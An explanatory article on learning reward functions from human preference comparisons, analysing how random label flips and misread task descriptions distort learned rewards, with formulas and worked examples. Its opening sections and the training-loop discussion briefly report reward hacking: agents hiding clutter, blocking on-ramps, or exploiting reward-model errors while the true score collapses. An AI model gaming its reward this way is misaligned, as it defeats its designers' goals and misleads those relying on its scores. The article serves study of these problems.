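# Reward learning when human raters misread the task or mislabel at random

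## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function. In chess, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win. Nobody has such a rule for most of what people want from a machine, so researchers often learn one from human judgements. A person compares two examples of behaviour and records which is better, and a program fits a reward function to thousands of these records. Researchers call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or preference-based reinforcement learning, and AI companies use it to train chatbots.

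Raters usually know the task only from a short written description. They may misinterpret it, and they occasionally press the wrong key. How much either error affects the finished system depends on how the reward function is learned from their comparisons.

### Why researchers learn the reward

Hand-written reward functions tend to capture the goal only roughly, and agents are good at finding ways to score well without achieving it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything put back where it belongs. Its reward function penalises visible clutter, so the robot could score well by hiding things under tables. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how a reward for high average speed could lead self-driving cars to block the on-ramps,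 which keeps slower traffic off the highway. The usual remedy is to watch the agent misbehave, edit the reward function and train again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports answers from the researchers behind eight publications about how they designed their rewards. All had tuned them by trial and error.

For some tasks, it is hard to write a reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper from which the modern setup descends, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and it is unclear what that formula should be, though anyone can recognise a clean table. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. An agent that only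 imitates also cannot do much better than the person it imitates (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). Nor can a person score everything the agent does, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

Christiano and colleagues had a person judge a small sample of behaviour and used a learned model to score the rest. They asked for comparisons because people answered "which is better?" more consistently than "how good is this?".

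### The training loop

Their system runs several processes at once. The policy, the neural network that picks the agent's actions, plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts. Software takes pairs of one- to two-second clips, called segments, from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a rater. The rater picks the better segment, declares a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. Another process fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the policy continues training with the updated model.

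People do only a small share of the work. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a rater took three to five seconds to compare each pair. The experiments used 700 human comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games, which took half an hour to five hours of human time per experiment and covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which the researchers had no reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

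Raters have to keep comparing the agent's behaviour while it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the agent in Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In three of nine games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. When comparisons continue during training, a rater sees such behaviour soon after it appears and can mark it down, but a rater who has misread the task may not recognise it as bad.

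### From choices to rewards

A rater's choice is not a reward, so the method needs an assumption that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the rewards that the reward model $\hat r$ assigns to them, summed over their time steps. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the first segment is then

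$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

This probability follows the logistic curve. It is 50% when the totals are equal and close to 0 or 100% when they are far apart. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss,

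$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big( y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \big),$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $p$ is the predicted chance, from the formula above, that the rater prefers the first segment. The label $y$ is 1 if the rater chose the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the current model gives the first segment a total reward of 2 and the second a total of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If the rater picks the first, the pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks the second, the pair adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training narrows the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is equal in size to the prediction error, which is 0.27 if the rater agrees with the model and 0.73 if not, so a disagreeing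 label has almost three times the effect of an agreeing one. The gap settles at 1 only if raters choose the first segment in about 73% of such comparisons, so the size of a learned reward difference depends on how consistently raters chose one side.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons determine only differences in reward, because adding the same constant to both segments' totals leaves every prediction unchanged. Large differences are also hard to learn. Ibarz and colleagues observe that a segment worth 10 gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100, so the model can tell 11 from 100 only if it happens to see other pairs that link them.

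### The same comparisons in language models

For a chatbot, the two segments become two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. A language model writes both answers, a rater picks one, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The paper's own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no separate reward model. It uses the fact that, at the optimum of the penalised problem, the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$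 the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO puts the log-ratio expression into the loss and adjusts the language model directly. A wrong label enters the same logistic loss with either method. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), preference training is now one of several stages. It follows training on example answers, is used alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

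### Oracle labels

Much of the research on these methods uses no human raters. Atari games and simulated robots come with a reward function, so researchers can hide it from the agent and have a program label each comparison by picking the segment that earned more reward. These labels, called oracle labels, contain no mistakes or misunderstandings.

Oracle labels are appealing partly because they are fast and cheap. A program answers at once, and a researcher can repeat a training run many times. Oracle labels also make it easier to evaluate the agent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that nobody has direct access to a human's reward function, so an agent trained on human labels can't be checked against an exact standard. With oracle labels, it can be checked against the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues used oracle labels in most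 of their experiments for these reasons, and researchers still do this. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only oracle labels.

Lee and colleagues call evaluation on perfect teachers unrealistic, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists access to an oracle as a limiting assumption of otherwise successful methods. People judge differently from an oracle. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour with the true total rewards displayed above the clips. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring segment because the other one looked clumsy.

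### From intended reward to recorded label

For most of their human experiments, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, followed by several hundred to several thousand pairs to compare. For Pong, the instructions were to "knock the ball past the opponent's orange paddle on the left" and not to let it past their own green paddle on the right.

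Between the mind of whoever wrote that line and the database of labels lie two steps:

intended reward → understood reward → recorded label

The intended reward is the reward function that the person who wrote the task description wants raters to apply. The understood reward is the one a rater actually applies after reading the description. The recorded label is the choice stored when the rater presses a key. Misreading the description makes the understood reward differ from the intended reward, while a random mistake makes the recorded label differ from the choice that the understood reward implies.

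In one segment of Pong, the agent returns the ball and the rally continues. In another, the agent wins the point. Raters are meant to prefer the second segment, but a rater who thinks the task is to hit the ball chooses the first. The human labels that Ibarz and colleagues collected for Pong contain this error, ranking hitting the ball above scoring. Another rater may understand the task but choose the first segment by pressing the wrong arrow key. The two labels are identical, so neither one alone shows which error produced it. The difference appears in the raters' other labels, because only the misreading recurs on every similar pair.

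Ibarz and colleagues drew this distinction when they traced why agents did badly. With oracle labels, they saw two possible causes: the reward model fits the data poorly, or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. Human labels add two more, mislabelling and a mismatch between the human's reward function and the true one. They used the game's score as the true reward, but the score does not always match what the person writing the instructions intends. For a simulated four-legged robot, the instructions Christiano and colleagues wrote made standing upright the first priority and speed only a tiebreaker, while the built-in reward merely included a bonus for staying upright. Human and oracle labels can therefore disagree even when raters understand the instructions correctly.

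### Flip rate and random-response rate

Researchers describe random mistakes with two easily confused numbers. The flip rate, written ε, is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the rater's own judgement. The random-response rate is the probability that the rater answers by coin toss. With two options, half of all coin tosses match the rater's own judgement, so the flip rate is half the random-response rate.

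Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters respond at random 10% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues made the same assumption and replaced the predicted preference $\hat P$ in the loss with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. Here the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise picks either segment with equal probability, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The "Mistake" teacher that Lee and colleagues simulate, with ε = 0.1, reverses 10% of labels, so it produces about twice as many wrong labels as a 10% random-response rate.

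The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some contrary choices, but mainly when the two segments are close in reward. At a gap of 5, it gives the rater only a 0.7% chance of picking the worse segment, and this chance shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. The chance of a slip of the finger doesn't depend on the gap. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their reason for the correction, which raises the 0.7% to 5.6% and keeps it at or above 5% however large the gap.

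A single value of ε is a simplification because it makes labeling errors equally likely on every pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* considers non-expert raters who err more often when two segments look alike, so the flip rate varies from pair to pair.

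## What random labelling mistakes do to the learned reward

A rater who understands the task but sometimes presses the wrong key produces the simplest kind of bad label. If every pair's label has the same probability ε of being flipped, a reward model trained on enough labels still learns which option in a pair is better, but it underestimates by how much. With fewer labels, it can also get the order wrong. Errors that are more common on some pairs than on others can distort the learned reward in ways that more labels won't correct.

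### How flips shrink reward gaps

Let $p$ be the chance that a rater judges the first of two segments to be better. A label can favour the first segment in two ways. Either the rater judges it better and records this correctly, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)p$, or the rater judges the second better and records the opposite, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-p)$. The share of labels that favour the first segment is therefore

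$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon .$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same expression to analyse noisy feedback. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives $q - 0.5 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-0.5)$. When ε is below 0.5, $q$ and $p$ are on the same side of 0.5, so the segment that raters really favour still gets most of the recorded labels. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information about which segment raters favour, and above 0.5 most labels favour the segment that raters like less.

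The size of the gap does not survive. Given many labels, the Bradley-Terry loss settles on the reward gap that reproduces the recorded share $q$, not the true share $p$. If the true gap is $\Delta$, the learned gap is

$$\Delta' = \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)e^{\Delta}+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon e^{\Delta}+1-\varepsilon}.$$

For small gaps this is close to $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$. As the true gap grows, the learned gap approaches $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and never passes it. At a flip rate of 10%, the cap is log 9, or about 2.20:

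| True gap | Raters judge the better segment better | Labels favour the better segment | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 89.97% | 2.19 |

In the learned reward, a gap of 1 shrinks by about a fifth and a gap of 4 by about half. Gaps of 4 and 8 end up almost the same size because raters mislabel even the clearest comparisons 10% of the time.

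### When the size of a gap matters

A program that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score needs only their order. An agent in a game or a simulation adds up rewards over many time steps, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, which can change which policy is best. Shrinking all gaps by the same factor would leave the best policy the same, since multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which total is largest.

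Suppose a robot has time for five clips' worth of behaviour. It can make one delivery, worth 8 more than an idle clip, and idle for the other four. Or it can tidy away five items, one per clip, each worth 1 more than idling. The true totals are 8 and 5, so it should make the delivery. If raters compare each activity with idling and flip 10% of labels, the learned totals are 2.19 for the delivery and 5 × 0.776 = 3.88 for the tidying, so the robot tidies. Adding direct comparisons between delivering and tidying narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. The gaps learned from the three kinds of comparison are inconsistent with one another, so no set of rewards can match them all. With equal numbers of each kind, the best-fitting totals are 2.56 for the delivery and 3.24 for the five items, and the robot still tidies.

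For the same reason, the order guarantee covers only pairs that raters compare directly. Suppose four options are worth 0, 5, 9 and 10, and raters compare 10 with 0, 5 with 0, and 9 with 5. At a 10% flip rate, the learned gaps are 2.20, 2.14 and 2.05 respectively. The option worth 9 gets a learned reward of 2.14 + 2.05 = 4.19, well above the 2.20 of the option worth 10. Real datasets usually connect options through more chains of comparisons, which makes so large a reversal less likely.

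Gap sizes also matter when reinforcement learning trains a chatbot with a penalty for drifting from its starting model. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 4 raises the odds of the better answer 55-fold. The learned gap of 2.05 raises them only about eightfold, so training changes the model much less. A developer could lower $\beta$ to compensate, but this would multiply all gaps by the same factor, so the unevenness would remain.

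*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both effects: the learned gaps shrink, and the order of the answers holds up better. The experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of chatbot answers, and swapped a random 0 to 50% of the labels before training. The average learned gap between preferred and rejected test answers halved at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 33% for Gemma-2-2B (two billion). The small-gap formula predicts halving at 25%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as the raters had, fell much more slowly. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to 30% swaps. A developer who monitors only accuracy would therefore miss most of the shrinkage in the gaps.

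*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar slow decline for a larger reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B. When half the training labels were assigned at random, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 25%, the model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, close to chance.

### Why mistakes cost extra labels

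With a limited number of labels, even the order of two segments is uncertain. If their true reward gap is 1, raters favour the better segment 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough to put the expected majority two standard errors clear of a tie. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the share favouring the better segment drops to 68.5%, and the same margin takes about 25 labels. At a flip rate of 40%, the share drops to 54.6%, and the same margin takes about 460 labels.

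Flipping labels at rate ε shrinks the better segment's lead over 50% by the factor 1 − 2ε, but it doesn't reduce the labels' random scatter. Scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a researcher needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to make up for the smaller lead. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The multiple in the example above is slightly higher because its clean labels also scatter less than the flipped ones.

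Chowdhury and colleagues prove a version of this rule for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their proof rests on several assumptions:

- Every label has the same flip rate, and the learner knows it.
- The training loss corrects for the flips, in a way that a later section explains.
- The model is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an answer is, up to a normalising constant, a weighted sum of fixed features.
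- The starting model's answers vary enough to reveal the weight of every feature.

With $d$ weights to learn from $n$ labels, the error in the weights is then at most on the order of $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. To keep this bound constant as $\varepsilon$ rises, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. A large neural network is not log-linear, and nobody knows $\varepsilon$ exactly, so the rule is only a rough guide for real systems.

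The same factor appears in the older theory of learning to sort examples into two classes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a proof, which goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988, that a candidate rule that disagrees with a fraction $R$ of clean labels disagrees with a fraction $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)R$ of the noisy ones. Flips don't change the ranking of candidate rules, even if none of them is perfect, but they shrink the differences between the rules' disagreement rates, so it takes more examples to find the best one.

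These proofs show how many labels are enough, but not whether a better method could need fewer. For classification with random label flips, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so no algorithm can avoid needing the extra examples in that setting. The bound holds even for a quantum computer that receives its examples as quantum states.

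More labels do not undo the compression. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no term for flipped labels, so more data only make the estimate of the compressed gap more precise. At a 10% flip rate, a million labels on a pair with a true gap of 4 still give a learned gap of about 2.05.

### When a network memorises wrong labels

The algebra assumes that each pair has many labels, or that the model treats similar pairs alike. Preference datasets often have a single label per pair, so there are no other labels for that pair to correct a mistake. The loss for one label keeps falling as the learned reward gap widens in favour of the option labelled better, whether or not the label is right. A network with enough parameters can therefore always lower its loss by fitting a wrong label as a special case.

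A flipped label affects training most when the model already strongly favours the correct option. If the model assigns a pair a reward gap of 4 in the correct direction, its prediction error is 0.018 on a correct label and 0.982 on a flipped one, so the flipped label changes the gap about 55 times as strongly. Correct labels on similar pairs counteract the mistake if the network has to score all these pairs much alike. The network can memorise the mistake, however, if it can distinguish the mislabelled pair from similar ones and training repeats the same data many times.

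*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and *CleanRM* (2026) analyse this formally for reward models trained on answers that people rate one at a time. Both split the expected loss on an answer into a part for the correct label and a part for the wrong one, each weighted by its probability. Where a wrong label is likely, the second part dominates, and both papers conclude that the model memorises the error. This argument fits answers that raters get wrong most of the time, but it doesn't explain why a network would memorise rare mistakes. At a flip rate of 10%, the two parts balance once the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, which is the cap from the compression formula. Rare mistakes become a problem because the network trains on the one label an answer actually received, not on the average over possible labels.

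In Wu's experiment each model went through the data only once, which left little opportunity to memorise it. DeBERTa became less confident instead. The share of test pairs that it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with no swaps to about zero with 50% swaps, while confident wrong rankings did not become more common. The correlation between answer length and reward also rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swaps, so the model partly relied on length as the signal from the labels weakened.

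### How accuracy falls as the flip rate rises

Developers usually stop training a language model well before it fits every label. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study how often a model trained this way will prefer the wrong answer on new examples. Their theory covers DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively.

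Im and Li simplify the task to make the mathematics tractable. The model chooses between two possible one-token responses, and the correct choice depends on which of two groups the prompt belongs to. The network represents each prompt as a vector of length one. The vectors in each group cluster around a central direction, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. How easy the task is depends on the angle $2\phi$ between the central directions and on a concentration $g$, which measures how tightly each group clusters. To check these assumptions, Im and Li examined Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for a set of test statements. The lengths varied by less than 1%, and the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the centre of their group.

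Early in training, the model's decision boundary depends mainly on an average of all the prompt vectors, each with a plus or minus sign according to its label. A flipped label reverses one sign. Random flips therefore shorten the average by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leave its expected direction unchanged. With $N$ examples, random scatter shifts the average by an amount of the order of $\sqrt{\log N/N}$. The boundary ends up in nearly the right place as long as the shortened average is large compared with the scatter. This leads to the paper's main result. If

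$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+g}{g}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $C$ depends on the angle and on the length of training, then with high probability the error rate on new examples is at most a constant times $\exp\!\big(-\frac{d\,g^2}{5(2+g)}\big)$, with $d$ the number of dimensions of the vectors. With thousands of dimensions and tight clusters, this is close to zero. The number of examples needed to tolerate a given flip rate grows at least roughly as $1/\big(g^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, so loosely clustered data make every flip more expensive. As ε approaches one half, the expected error rate rises to 50% along an almost straight line.

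The theorem describes the shape of the curve better than it describes any real dataset. Its formal version requires $\cos\phi$ to be below 1/5 and $\tan\phi$ to be at most $\sqrt{\log N}$. These conditions can both hold only if $N$ exceeds $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion examples.

Experiments at ordinary sizes show the predicted shape. Im and Li first trained a linear model on 512-dimensional artificial data, with hundreds to thousands of training examples, and averaged each result over 100 runs. When the clusters were tight or the dataset was large, accuracy stayed nearly flat at low flip rates. Otherwise, it began to fall at much lower flip rates. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that Anthropic had compiled to test models for particular attitudes, with flip rates from 0 to 50% in five-point steps. They chose these sets over HH-RLHF because an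 estimated 25% or more of HH-RLHF's labels are already noisy.

One set concerned "willingness to make acausal trades", and the centres of its two groups were 18.3 units apart in the model's representation. In the other set, on "desire to remove safety precautions", the centres were only 5.1 units apart. Accuracy on the first set held up to much higher flip rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly. The pattern was similar for all three losses. The distances also varied by model. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest distances and was the least robust to flips, while the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest and was the most robust.

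These are easy tasks with short answers, and choosing between two long, similar chatbot replies is probably closer to the poorly separated case. The tests also measure only whether the model ranks the answers correctly, so a model could pass them with heavily compressed rewards.

### Simulated raters with different faults

For their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that simulates raters with several different faults. It starts from a generalised Bradley-Terry formula,

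$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)},$$

where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards of the two segments at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of a segment. Here $\beta$ sets how consistently the rater picks the better segment, from coin tosses at $\beta = 0$ to perfect consistency as $\beta$ goes to infinity. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 gives early steps less weight. Each simulated rater departs from the oracle in one respect:

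| Rater | Rule | Answer if the same pair comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the formula with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | May change |
| Mistaken | Picks the higher total, then flips the label with ε = 0.1 | May change |
| Myopic | Picks the higher weighted total, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Stays the same |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold | Stays the same |
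| Tie-giving | Records a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Stays the same |

The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average return over the length of a segment, so it rises as the agent improves.

Only the stochastic and mistaken raters make random errors. The stochastic rater behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, so with unlimited data the reward model recovers the true gaps. A different $\beta$ would multiply all gaps by the same number, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The mistaken rater picks the better segment 90% of the time whether the true gap is 1 or 100, so its labels on a single pair contain no information about the size of the gap.

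The myopic rater resembles a person who has misread the task. This rater gives the last seven steps of a 50-step segment more than half the weight. Suppose one segment earns 1 point per step for only its first 25 steps, and another earns 1 point per step for only its last ten. The true totals are 25 and 10, but the weighted totals are 0.67 and 6.5, so the myopic rater chooses the second segment every time, and repeating the comparison doesn't correct the error. The damage may still be smaller than from a real misreading, because the reward model scores each step without taking into account its position in the segment. If the same situation appears early in some segments and late in others, part of the error averages out.

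Skipping and tie-giving raters never prefer the worse segment, though a tie pushes the learned reward gap between slightly different segments towards zero. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with all of these raters on two walking and two robot-arm tasks. The algorithms often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic raters. They did fairly well with the skipping and tie-giving raters, and on the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, they did better than with oracle labels. The stochastic rater probably did harm because the fixed number of comparisons was too small for its errors to average out.

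Researchers still use these raters. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the oracle, mistaken and tie-giving ones. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) repeats its experiments on personalised robots with B-Pref noise added. With 12 simulated users and ordinary reward-model training, the noise lowered average satisfaction from 0.341 to 0.311 on one task but raised it from 0.250 to 0.309 on another.

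### Errors that depend on what the rater sees

Flip rates can also differ by direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) writes the share of labels recorded for the first option as $q = (1-\varepsilon_0)p + \varepsilon_1(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of judgements that favour the first option, $\varepsilon_0$ is the flip rate for those judgements, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the flip rate for judgements that favour the second. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 15% and $\varepsilon_1$ is 5%, the first option wins most of the labels only when raters favour it more than 56% of the time. Any true reward advantage it has below about 0.25 then becomes a learned disadvantage. Showing the options in random positions cancels this bias if "first" means the left side of the screen. It doesn't help if the flip rate depends on a property of the options,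 such as length, and the model then learns a reward for that property.

Errors of this kind are an example of feature-dependent noise. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* defines this noise with a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the rater flips the label for two stretches of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $N$ is constant, it is the ordinary flip rate. The paper proposes several functions that vary with the pair.

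In similarity noise, errors become more likely as the two behaviours become more alike:

$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{1}{\lVert\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2)\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a behaviour. At a squared distance of 4, the rater flips a quarter of the labels. Below 2, flips outnumber correct labels, and at 1 or less every label is wrong. People who can't tell two clips apart would guess, and guessing gives at most 50% wrong labels, so this function is harsher than real confusion.

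Magnitude noise depends on a conspicuous feature, such as the forces in a simulated robot's joints, which can make its motion look unstable. If $\Delta$ is the difference in the average size of this feature between the two behaviours, then

$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\log(1+|\Delta|)\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1, the flip rate is two thirds if the first behaviour has the larger forces and one third if the second does. It thus depends on the order of presentation, although the paper's definition assumes that order makes no difference. A person put off by jerky motion would mark it down in either position, much as the volunteers mentioned earlier marked down clumsy-looking robots. Such a rater errs only when the jerkier behaviour is the better one, and does so every time.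 In effect, the understood reward includes a penalty that the intended reward lacks.

Uncertainty-aware noise flips the labels of pairs with the smallest reward gaps under the current reward model. A hybrid version ranks pairs by a weighted average of this uncertainty and one of the other measures. The paper also uses language models as raters, on the grounds that they tend to judge by salient features. A later section covers how well methods for detecting wrong labels handle such noise.

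More labels can help reveal the true order of a pair only if that pair's own flip rate is below one half, even when the average rate is low. Diochnos describes Massart noise, a standard model in which the flip rate may vary from example to example but must stay below a limit that is itself under one half. Under this model, repeated labelling would eventually reveal the true order of every pair. With similarity or magnitude noise, the flip rate can exceed one half on some pairs. Extra labels on those pairs strengthen the wrong answer, as they do when raters have misunderstood the task.

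Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when flip rates differ between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. Their argument requires flips to be unrelated to the examples' content, and Wu's results suggest how much this matters. When Wu swapped a random 30% of the labels, DeBERTa ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest learned gaps changed 23% of the rankings, while swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps changed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% changed by swapping half of all labels at random.

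## What a misread task description does to the learned reward

Raters who misread the task description give the same wrong answer on every pair the misreading affects. Extra labels therefore bring the learned reward closer to the reward the raters understood and reduce uncertainty about it, but don't bring it closer to what the description's writer wanted.

### Reversed priorities in the Hopper task

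Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right. Height was only a tiebreaker between robots that had moved roughly the same distance. A rater who skims these instructions could reverse the order of the two criteria.

Take four clips and write each as (distance, height): A (3, 1), B (2, 3), C (1, 2) and D (0, 0). The two readings give these labels:

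| Pair | Distance first (intended) | Height first (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | C |
| A and D | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| B and D | B | B |
| C and D | C | C |

The intended order is A, B, C, D, but the rater applies the order B, C, A, D. Only two of the six labels change, and both involve A, the clip that should rank first.

Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of distance and height. To rank C above A, the weight on height must be more than twice the weight on distance. If training on these six pairs continues, the weight on height keeps growing while the weight on distance levels off at about 0.16, so distance eventually has almost no effect on the reward. A jump on the spot with height 4 would then outscore all four clips, so the policy learns to jump high rather than far.

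A rater who understands the task but records the wrong choice at random a third of the time also matches the intended labels about four times in six, but taking the majority of repeated labels removes most of this rater's errors. A majority of 15 labels on one pair is right about 91% of the time, and a majority of 51 is right more than 99% of the time. For the height-first rater, the majority on A and B is wrong however many labels there are. If this rater also flips 10% of labels at random, a majority of 15 still gets that pair right only about three times in 100,000.

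The misread labels look better than randomly flipped ones in a routine check, where developers test a reward model on labels they held back from training. A model can predict every held-back label of a consistent height-first rater, but if a third of the labels are flipped at random, no model can be expected to predict more than two thirds of them.

### When only some raters misread

Hiring more people helps if they misread the task in different ways, or if few of them misread it. A shared misreading can distort the learned reward even when well under half of the raters hold it. Suppose 60% of raters put distance first and 40% put height first, and each of the six pairs of four clips gets the same large number of labels. Clip A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, and all of those with D. Clip B wins 40% of its comparisons with A, and all of those with C and D. When every pair has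 equally many labels, the Bradley-Terry model ranks clips by the sum of their win rates. The sum is 2.2 for A and 2.4 for B, so B gets the higher reward even though most raters prefer A to B.

The tipping point in this example is one third of raters. It stays there if all raters also flip labels at the same rate, because such flips pull all the totals towards the middle without changing their order.

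Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about raters who work under stress. They express the preference used in training as an average over raters' states. Independent effects centred on a stable preference act like label noise and average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains. They also note that correlation between raters reduces the number of effectively independent labels. The paper proposes a hypothesis and ways to test it but reports no experiment. The averaging argument doesn't depend on stress, and it applies equally when many raters misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

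### Wrong goals and wrong priorities

A rater can misunderstand the goal, the priority among criteria, how the environment works, what the agent can do, or the question itself. Each mistake changes the labels on a different set of pairs.

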